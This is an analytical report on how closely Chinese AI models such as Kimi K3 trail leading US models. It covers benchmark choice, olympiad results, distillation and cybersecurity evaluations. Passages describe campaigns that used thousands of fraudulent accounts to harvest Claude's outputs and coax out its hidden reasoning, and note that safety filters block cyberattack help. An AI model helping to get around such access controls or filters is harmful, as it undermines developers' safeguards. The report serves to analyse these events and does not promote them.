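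### The tests Moonshot chose for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), listed 35 results: 8 in coding, 12 in agent tasks such as web research and office work, 3 in reasoning and knowledge, and 12 in vision. Five tests appeared twice, once with tools and once without, so the list covered 30 different tests. Scaling01 noticed that it had no tests of very long documents, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or research-level mathematics, and none that measured how many tokens a model needed to reach an answer.

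Later results cover some of the omitted subjects. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, extends the earlier list of tests. It includes a long-document test on which K3 came first of six models, with 74.7% to Fable 5's 70%, and a test of research physics on which K3 scored 23.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%. The longer list still had no dedicated test of cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics, and outsiders have since found K3 far behind in two of those three subjects.

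The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis also flagged a higher rate of hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. The launch list had no test devoted to hallucinations.

The comparison within the list was also uneven. Moonshot ran K3 at its highest effort setting, used its own agent program for most of the coding tests, and took many rivals' scores from other organisations. On SWE-Marathon, a long coding test, K3 beat Fable 5 by 42% to 35%. But Fable 5 automatically passes requests that trigger its usage policy to the weaker Opus 4.8, which happened on 35% of these tasks. Moonshot disclosed this and acknowledged that it may have lowered Fable 5's score.

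Moonshot had ordinary reasons for choosing the tests it listed, since it sells coding and office tools and a launch announcement is advertising. It also said that K3 trailed the two best American models overall. K3 didn't come first on any of the three tests that Moonshot identified as its own, where a developer has the most freedom to favour its model. The list is therefore reasonable evidence about coding, office work and vision, but it cannot show that K3 matched the frontier in every skill.

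### The case that followers' breadth is real

The strongest evidence that followers can match more than a frontier model's best-known scores comes from AA-Briefcase, a held-out test whose tasks Artificial Analysis keeps private. It asks models to produce spreadsheets and other documents from thousands of input files. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 scored 1,543, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. On the usual reading of such ratings, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons between the two. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, scored 727 points lower than K3. But K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so it did not match the leaders' quality cheaply.

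Lambert assumed in April that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, since they want to appear close behind. But he rejected this as the explanation for their success, and pointed to many obscure tests on which open-weight models do surprisingly well, with WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as exceptions. He also found the models less robust in use, especially in long sessions, which users had to restart more often than sessions with Claude or OpenAI's coding agent.

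After K3's launch, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* went further, calling K3 a true frontier model and cutting its estimate of the overall gap to three to five months. It attributed Moonshot's success to well-understood work on data, algorithms and training environments, with only a little help from copying from American models. The newsletter writer thezvi was more sceptical in *On Kimi K3*, estimating a lag of about six months and suggesting that K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

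Lambert argues that Chinese developers can match a skill as long as somebody can build a training environment that resembles the test. This fits the mixed results better than the view that followers match every skill or the view that they match only the best-known scores. It would explain why K3 did well on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are secret but of a familiar kind, while open-weight models did badly on unfamiliar puzzles. Unlike memorising answers, training on similar tasks may make a model better at that kind of work, which helps its users, though the improvement may not extend to other subjects.

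This account also helps explain why indices give different results. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since about autumn 2025, but scaling01's trend lines on the ECI show no sign of the Chinese frontier catching up. One of several possible reasons scaling01 gives is that the Artificial Analysis index measures highly visible skills that developers can easily improve with reinforcement learning.

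Followers can widen their range by training on more kinds of task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas at once, with gains in every one. Moonshot built the new model by giving K3 much more post-training, so it achieved these gains without pre-training a larger model. However, the company's evidence for such wide gains is limited, because the announcement leads with just 14 benchmarks, in coding, science and office work.

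The evidence so far suggests that followers' progress extends beyond the best-known scores, but unevenly. They have come close to the frontier in much of coding and office work, including on some tests they could not have seen beforehand. They remain well behind in research mathematics and in building cyberattacks.

### Telling training for the test from a narrow range of skills

A follower may score high on a public test and low on a held-out one because its developer trained for the public test, or because the held-out test requires a skill the model lacks. Evaluators could distinguish these causes by writing a private version of the public benchmark, with new problems of the same kinds and difficulty, and running leaders and followers on both versions.

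Suppose a leader and a follower both score 80% on the public version of a test. If the leader scores 79% on a held-out twin and the follower scores 60%, much of the follower's public score came from preparation. If both score about 79%, the follower has the skill, and its poor results on other held-out tests come from different skills or greater difficulty. A model with a true weakness in the subject should trail the leader by similar odds on both versions. The twin has to match the original closely, so comparing SWE-bench Verified with PortBench can't show whether a follower's score came from preparation or skill, because the first involves fixing faults in existing code and the second involves rewriting whole programs.

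An easier check is to run the same problems under different conditions. K3 scored 67.5% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE in Moonshot's agent program and 67.3% in the simple program that the benchmark's official leaderboard uses. Its score therefore did not depend on Moonshot's software, but this check cannot show whether K3 had trained on similar problems.

Evaluators could also check whether neighbouring skills improve when a follower starts working on a subject. If Z.ai's next model gets better at CyberGym-style searches for flaws but not at building attacks, its training is probably narrow. If it improves at both, including on private networks that Z.ai has never seen, the company has built a broader skill.

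## What do newly set competition problems show about the real lag?

Writing a private version of a public benchmark takes work, but competitions produce something close to one every year. Organisers set new problems similar to past ones and keep them secret until the day of the competition, so a model that finished training before then cannot have memorised the answers. The best followers look much closer to the leaders on these problems than on most held-out benchmarks. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), two Chinese companies were the first to announce perfect scores.

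### Conditions for a clean test

We can be sure that a model didn't train on a contest's problems only if its developer froze it before the contest. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the March 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so the dates alone cannot rule out that its training data included the problems.

Models also need similar compute budgets for a fair comparison, because one that makes hundreds of attempts and checks them will beat an equally able one that answers once. Nvidia's official entry at the 2026 IMO generated about 707 million tokens to find its six proofs.

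Grading has to be independent, and proofs are best graded by people. Official graders gave Nvidia's entry 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), AI graders had credited the entry's answers to Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave those answers one point each.

Finally, the model should not have access to near-copies of the problems. A newly worded problem may rely on an old idea, and solutions appear online soon after a contest. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), the coding-software company Cline ran eight models on the IMO problems, told them not to use the internet, and then checked their records for browsing.

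### How the tests work

MathArena, the best-known series of tests using new mathematics problems, comes from researchers in Zurich and Sofia. Their *Proof or Bluff* (2025) tested models on the 2025 USA olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Experts marked the proofs, and every model struggled. *MathArena* (2025) extended the approach to 162 problems from seven competitions.

When a contest asks for a number, a program checks the model's final answer. Proofs take more effort to mark. The organisers of Miklós Schweitzer, an undergraduate contest, accepted one set of AI solutions and did not tell their jury where it came from. The jury of the Putnam, another undergraduate contest, marked six sets knowing that AI had written them. For the 2026 USA olympiad, AI graders marked the solutions first, and MathArena's staff then reviewed every one. By May 2026, the average score across MathArena's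 benchmarks was 84%, up from 45% a year earlier. GPT-5.5 did best overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best open-weight model.

Programming contests are easier to grade. Vals AI runs each finished program against the official tests of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both score 100%. But the score averages three years of contests, so some of the problems are much older than the models.

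### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2025 to 2026

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, a gold-level result. Both systems differed from the companies' ordinary products. Google had given its Gemini Deep Think extra reinforcement learning, a collection of worked solutions, and hints for IMO problems, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The public models that MathArena tested on the same problems scored below 40%.

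DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025, about four months after the leaders' results. It was also a specialized system for writing proofs. According to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, one part looks for faults in a proof and another checks whether the criticism is justified. DeepSeek reported gold-level performance on the 2025 IMO, but those problems had been public for four months. It also reported 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, which is held in December, so even the latest available problems were nearly a year old.

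The four-month lag is therefore the time between two announcements, and only the leaders' results came from fresh problems. DeepSeek would be ahead of Google if we counted from public release. A commenter on *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* pointed out that anyone could download DeepSeek's gold-level system while Google still restricted its own to selected testers.

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the social media company also known as RedNote, announced 42 points out of 42 on the IMO. The conditions were much better this time, because companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and the IMO's organisers graded the answers, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

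Neither entry was a generally released model. Huawei's was an agent built for competitions and able to use algebra and geometry software (钟, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*). Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 was still in beta (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). ARC Prize's results list a preview with the date 14 August.

The leaders scored 35 points a year earlier, so the perfect scores put the lag at no more than about twelve months, though the two years' problems may differ in difficulty. The lag nearly disappears when the comparison is with the leaders' current models. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported 42 points for all four. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and about five weeks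 before the date of Xiaohongshu's preview. These short lags are hard to interpret because a contest in which several models get perfect scores cannot show any advantage the leaders still have.

At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of 12 problems, which would have placed it second among the human teams, and OpenAI's system solved all 12. Followers don't seem to have published a comparable result, so the contest does not yet show how long the lag is.

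### The same problems in different hands

Other tests of the 2026 IMO problems separate the models more clearly. The table gives points out of 42. Cline ran several attempts and kept each model's best score on each problem. The other two columns come from *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026), which gave no points to a proof missing an essential step. AI auditors checked those proofs, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

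| Model | Cline | Developer's own agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

AutoFyn is an agent program that starts each round of work with a fresh session and searches for counterexamples to the model's claims. Without changes to either model, it raised GLM-5.2's score from well below the gold cutoff of 29 to above it, and cut GLM-5.2's deficit against Opus 4.8 from 7.3 points to 2.7. The agent programs also differed in running time and tools, so AutoFyn's method alone may not explain the gains.

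Kimi K3's 35 points depend on AI graders, which gave it full marks on Problem 3, one of the two problems on which AI graders scored Nvidia's system too high. If K3's proof had earned only one point, its total would have been 29. Cline's graders, however, had reference solutions to compare with, which should have made them more reliable.

K3's best attempts also cost more, at $5.13 against $3.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 30 points for 12 cents. These prices cover only the use of finished models, and a developer trying to copy the ability would also have to pay for training.

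*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares leaders and followers on four of the year's olympiads. In each cell below, the first score comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The second comes from the paper's own workflow, HOA, in which a separate session reviews each answer and returns it with a list of faults.

| Model | Programming, IOI (of 600) | Mathematics, IMO (of 6) | Physics (of 30) | Chemistry (of 100) |
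|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 562 → 600 | 6 → 6 | 30 → 30 | 87.8 → 97.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 400 → 600 | 4 → 6 | 30 → 30 | 65.0 → 97.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 347 → 411 | 4 → 4 | 28.4 → 28.8 | 58.7 → 60.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 249 → 428 | 2 → 4 | 28.3 → 29.9 | 54.8 → 58.8 |

With Codex, K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 162 points in programming and about 23 in chemistry. With HOA, both gaps nearly disappeared. In programming, this is partly because neither model could score higher than 600. In chemistry, both models scored below the maximum, but HOA also gave them a reference library built from textbooks and older olympiad problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 stayed far behind in both subjects, so extra review does not close the gap for every follower.

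The Codex scores may exaggerate K3's weakness. Codex is OpenAI's own software and could suit OpenAI's model better. The mathematics test also required proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so a model could fail because it wrote poor Lean. On 50 older Putnam problems in Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46 with an ordinary agent and K3 solved 4. With the full workflow, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 and K3 solved 47, although Zhang and colleagues call these results provisional. HOA's longer runs also use more computing power, so a follower that needs them to catch up has not matched the leader using the same amount of computing power.

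The physics scores are close for all four models. *ScienceArena* (2026), which covers thirteen olympiad-style exams, also found followers strong in physics. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came second on the 2025 international olympiad, behind a Gemini model. GPT-5.5 led on all four 2026 exams, but the testers treat these exams as public benchmarks and do not claim the models had never seen them.

### How well can six problems separate two models?

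One more solved problem raises a model's score by 16.7 percentage points in a contest of six and by 3.3 points in a contest of thirty. If the problems were a random sample, a score p on n problems would have a standard error of:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that solves five of six problems scores 83%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Solving 25 of 30 gives the same score with a standard error of 7 points.

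Perfect scores are less conclusive than they look, especially when there are few problems. A model with a 61% chance of solving each problem would get a perfect score in about one of every twenty six-problem contests. To do so equally often with thirty problems, it would need about a 90% chance on each.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex solved two IMO problems that K3 did not, and K3 solved none that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. If the models were equally able, each of those two problems would have been just as likely to be solved only by K3, so GPT-5.6 Sol would be the one to solve both a quarter of the time. In a contest of thirty problems, the same percentage difference in scores would mean ten such problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be the one to solve all ten only once in 1,024 times.

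Real contests separate strong models even less well than this suggests, because many of the problems are too easy for them. In Cline's test, seven of the eight models earned full marks on Problems 1, 4 and 5, so every difference between those seven came from the other three problems. At the other extreme, Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 failed Problem 3 in all 18 runs that Hasan and colleagues gave them.

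A model's score also varies by chance from run to run. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a specially adapted system that scored 535.4 live at the 2026 IOI, ahead of the best human's 498.27. Five later runs of a more general version scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the worst would have lost to that contestant. Averaging repeated runs evens out this variation, but it cannot correct for a set of problems that happens to suit one model.

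Small changes in set-up also affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on older mathematics contests, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, a difference of up to three problems on a contest of thirty. *Beyond Benchmarks* therefore uses proof contests to track the whole field's progress and warns against using them to rank models.

### Fresh problems of a familiar kind

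Olympiad problems are short, and contestants solve them with school-level mathematics in a few hours. New problems resemble those from decades of past exams, so a follower can train on similar ones. The skill it gains may not extend to mathematics that looks different.

Kimi K3's lag was only about a week by Das's IMO test, but FrontierMath suggests that this short lag did not extend very far beyond it. An early FrontierMath result noted by scaling01 had K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which implies a lag of more than seven months.

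The leaders had been improving quickly. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). K3 scored 39%, less than half of Claude Fable 5's score. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath may have helped its own models, but it would not explain Anthropic's lead.

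The two results likely differ because research-level problems demand specialised knowledge and developers have far fewer examples to train on. Ease of grading probably isn't the reason, since a program can check answers in FrontierMath as well as in many contests. A FrontierMath score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a good test of whether Moonshot's extra post-training is enough to close the gap.

MathArena has begun to use problems that are both new and less familiar. Its ArXivMath benchmark takes questions from newly published mathematics papers and had 103 of them from the first four months of 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on research-level questions. With 103 questions, the standard error of such a score would be about 4 percentage points, much smaller than for any olympiad. To measure the lag from such scores, testers would have to run older frontier models and the newest followers on the same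 questions. But MathArena stops running older models to save money and estimates their missing scores statistically.

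## How much can a follower gain by training on a leader's outputs?

American officials and AI companies often blame distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, for how quickly Chinese models catch up. Distillation probably lets a follower reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power. But it works better for narrow skills than for broad ability, and followers still have to do a lot of expensive training themselves.

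### From collected answers to a trained model

A follower usually goes through four steps:

1. It gathers prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing software faults, and sends them to the leader's model.
2. It filters the answers. A program can discard wrong answers in mathematics and code, and another model can grade the rest.
3. It fine-tunes its own model on the answers it kept, training the model to predict them token by token.
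4. It improves the result with reinforcement learning. The leader's model can help here too, as a judge that scores the follower's attempts.

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical fine-tuning dataset has around a million prompts, and thinks good prompts are often harder to get than good answers.

Distillation also has a stricter meaning, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. In strict distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a token w and q(w) is the student's, training minimises:

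−Σ p(w) log q(w), summed over every possible token

A student trained only on the teacher's text minimises −log q(t), where q(t) is the probability the student assigns to t, the token the teacher produced. Averaged over the tokens the teacher could produce, this loss equals the cross-entropy loss for a student trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities. Both losses therefore push the student in the same direction on average, but a single token carries much less information than the full set of probabilities.

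Followers cannot use the strict form of distillation on Claude or GPT because the leaders' interfaces don't provide the information it needs, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Developers can use it on their own models and on open-weight ones. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how some form of distillation is now common in the post-training of frontier models.

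### Early imitations of ChatGPT

In the months after ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained their own models, with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations.

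The imitators mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, they did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. But when ChatGPT answered with a list, the best-trained imitator also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the untrained model. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was a list only slightly more often. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but they seem to have taken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

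Narrow imitation worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on them raised the largest model's score on that test from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Training the same model on broad conversations instead lowered its score from 20% to 15%.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model (the model after pre-training) helps more than additional imitation data. Followers now have much stronger base models and much more data, so broad imitation may work better than it did in 2023. Later work has again shown the advantage of narrow imitation.

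### Smaller students of DeepSeek-R1

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's output. Epoch AI lists their scores on AIME (a mathematics contest), MATH (a set of easier competition problems) and GPQA. The sizes are in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest fine-tuned model here is far smaller.

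| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every score falls as the student gets smaller. The 7-billion-parameter student's score is much closer to R1's on MATH than on GPQA, mostly because MATH was easy for both models. R1's odds of success were 2.8 times the student's on MATH, 2.6 times on GPQA and 3.2 times on AIME. The smallest student's GPQA score is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

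These students also had an easier job than most followers, because R1 shows its full reasoning.

### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI used the same students to estimate how much pre-training compute distillation saves. Without a teacher, a model would need multiple orders of magnitude more compute to match them on MATH, but only several times more on GPQA. The difference suggests that savings on one well-chosen benchmark are a poor guide to savings across a frontier model's full range of skills.

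For broader ability, Epoch AI relies on two rougher comparisons. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially knowledge-heavy ones.

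From this, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. A follower with a tenth of a leader's compute would therefore make up only part of the difference. The estimate combines savings in data and in parameters, neither of which converts neatly into compute.

It also leaves out the work of making distillation succeed. Interconnects notes that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert says that the best open reasoning dataset still comes from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, although many people have tried to improve on it with stronger teachers.

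### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

| Developer | Exchanges | What they sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
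| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic traced the accounts by matching technical records to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

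Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share, which Interconnects considers negligible, would be roughly 1.5 to 4 billion tokens at the same rate, but Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Token counts alone don't show how much a follower gained, especially since DeepSeek used some of its exchanges for grading and for rewording sensitive answers.

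In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, it accused seven China-based developers of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*).

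Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold China back. China's commerce ministry said similar accusations from US officials had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

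Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it stands to gain if its account is believed. Its records are detailed, and other companies confirmed some of them. The records are evidence that the exchanges took place, but they don't establish how the exchanges affected the Chinese models. Chinese companies are also not the only ones that distill competitors' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* recounts that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

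Leaders and governments have tried to make distillation harder. Anthropic built software to detect it, tightened its checks on new accounts, shared what it knew with other companies, and began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. By May, a US congressional committee had advanced a bill against the practice, and the White House had issued an executive order. Congress was also examining American companies that build on Chinese models. Interconnects argues that such measures could hurt American academics and small companies more than Chinese developers, and that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible. Anthropic reported larger numbers in June and September, which suggests that its own measures had not stopped the practice, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

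### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on a leader's answers is only the start of post-training. Lambert argues that it matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. During reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts at each task, because training on another model's work doesn't show it which of its own habits lead to failure. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage, and a follower can't get them from a leader.

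A model can even learn to reason without worked examples from a teacher. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from a base model with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, just short of R1's 79.8%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 on several thousand worked examples before reinforcement learning.

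Beren (2026) concludes from this in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that Chinese developers use distillation mainly because it is cheap. If they lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write examples, much as American developers pay experts for theirs. Interconnected, an investor's blog, also predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt small independent developers more than large technology companies.

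The commentator Ben Thompson, by contrast, argued in July that distillation was becoming more important, because followers could use leaders' best models to judge attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert and Brand reply that a large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts, so a judge like Claude Fable 5 would be too expensive and too slow. Anthropic's figures support this for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of such a run. The figures are less conclusive for Alibaba, whose alleged 151 million exchanges would be enough to judge several runs, although its reported aim was to capture Claude's reasoning.

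Followers can also use a leader's model to write tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that some developers used Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks, and Lambert considers hard, well-built tasks one of the scarcest ingredients. Reinforcement learning therefore depends more on the leaders than Beren suggests.

Lambert thinks distillation gains a follower "a few months on a specific domain", mostly when the follower's model is new to a subject. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because saving several times the compute on one stage doesn't necessarily shorten the whole process by much. Lambert and Beren have worked for organisations that train models on other models' outputs, so they are not neutral either. But the sequence they describe, fine-tuning first and then extensive reinforcement learning, matches the published recipes for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

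### What a leader's outputs leave out

Reasoning is the most valuable part of an answer for training, and leaders generally hide it. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning and then stopped, probably because it feared distillation. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers and Moonshot later tried something similar, which suggests that followers also value the reasoning.

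Training on reconstructed reasoning probably works less well than training on the original. As R1-Zero improved, it began to stop, reconsider and try another approach, and at one point its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. An explanation written afterward would tend to leave out such false starts, so a model trained on it would see fewer examples of how to recover from them.

Leaders can also deny followers access to a model altogether, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports only one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Brand expects leaders to restrict their best models more and more. These restrictions may not hurt followers much in familiar subjects, where a weaker teacher model may work just as well. They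 matter more in subjects where only the newest models are any good, such as research-level physics.

Finally, leaders block answers on some subjects. Filters around Claude and GPT stop many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a follower that collects these models' answers will find few examples of such help.

### Kimi K3's weak results in cybersecurity

Kimi K3's results seemed to show the effect of these filters. In July 2026, it came close to the leaders on many general benchmarks but did badly on ExploitBench when UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability. They also tested it on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish.

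| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with full code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's score of zero is very unlikely to be bad luck. A model with a 10% chance of full code execution on each task would fail all 41 only about once in 75 tries. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals don't explain the score either. K3 did somewhat better in the network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models completed it in six or seven.

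The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, K3 would have learned coding and office work but little about advanced attacks, because Claude's filters block answers about those. The institutes tested the American models with their filters off, so they measured an ability that followers could hardly have learned from filtered answers.

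This explanation depends on Moonshot having relied heavily on Claude, which is disputed. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly objected that nobody had produced evidence for this (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 became public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and Lambert thinks that was probably too late for it to have contributed to K3's training. Older Claude models could still have contributed.

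Even if K3 did learn from Claude, Moonshot may never have encountered the filters. Anthropic's list of what Moonshot sought in its earlier campaign includes coding and computer vision but not cybersecurity. Moonshot also published no cybersecurity benchmark results for K3, which would make sense if it hadn't worked on the subject.

K3 was also far behind in research mathematics, where leaders have no obvious reason to block questions. So a follower can evidently fall well short in a difficult subject even when leaders don't block questions about it.

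K3's weakness in cybersecurity was not unusual for an open-weight model. The British institute had earlier estimated that such models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and The Decoder finds the new results consistent with that estimate. K3 was about five months behind overall on the preliminary ECI. Leaders had improved so quickly at building attacks that a lag of ordinary length could have produced a very large difference in scores.

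Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that filters aren't a lasting barrier, because it reportedly more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score within months. Z.ai could have found unblocked examples somewhere, but the gain seems more likely to have come from its own training. Filters may have made K3 somewhat weaker, but a lack of effort and the general lag explain its results at least as well.

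A comparison with biology would help separate these causes, because leaders restrict dangerous requests there too. If distillation and filters explain K3's profile, K3 should trail by more in the restricted parts of biology than in equally hard unrestricted parts.

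## Do private training environments and user data give leaders a lasting advantage?

A follower that has learned what it can from a leader's answers still has to do its own reinforcement learning, which requires tasks to practise on and a way to score each attempt. Leaders get these from environments they buy or build in private and from records of what their users do, neither of which followers can download. Followers are quickly catching up on environments by buying some and generating others. User data may keep leaders ahead for longer, but the only detailed published results show small gains from it.

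### Eight attempts at one task

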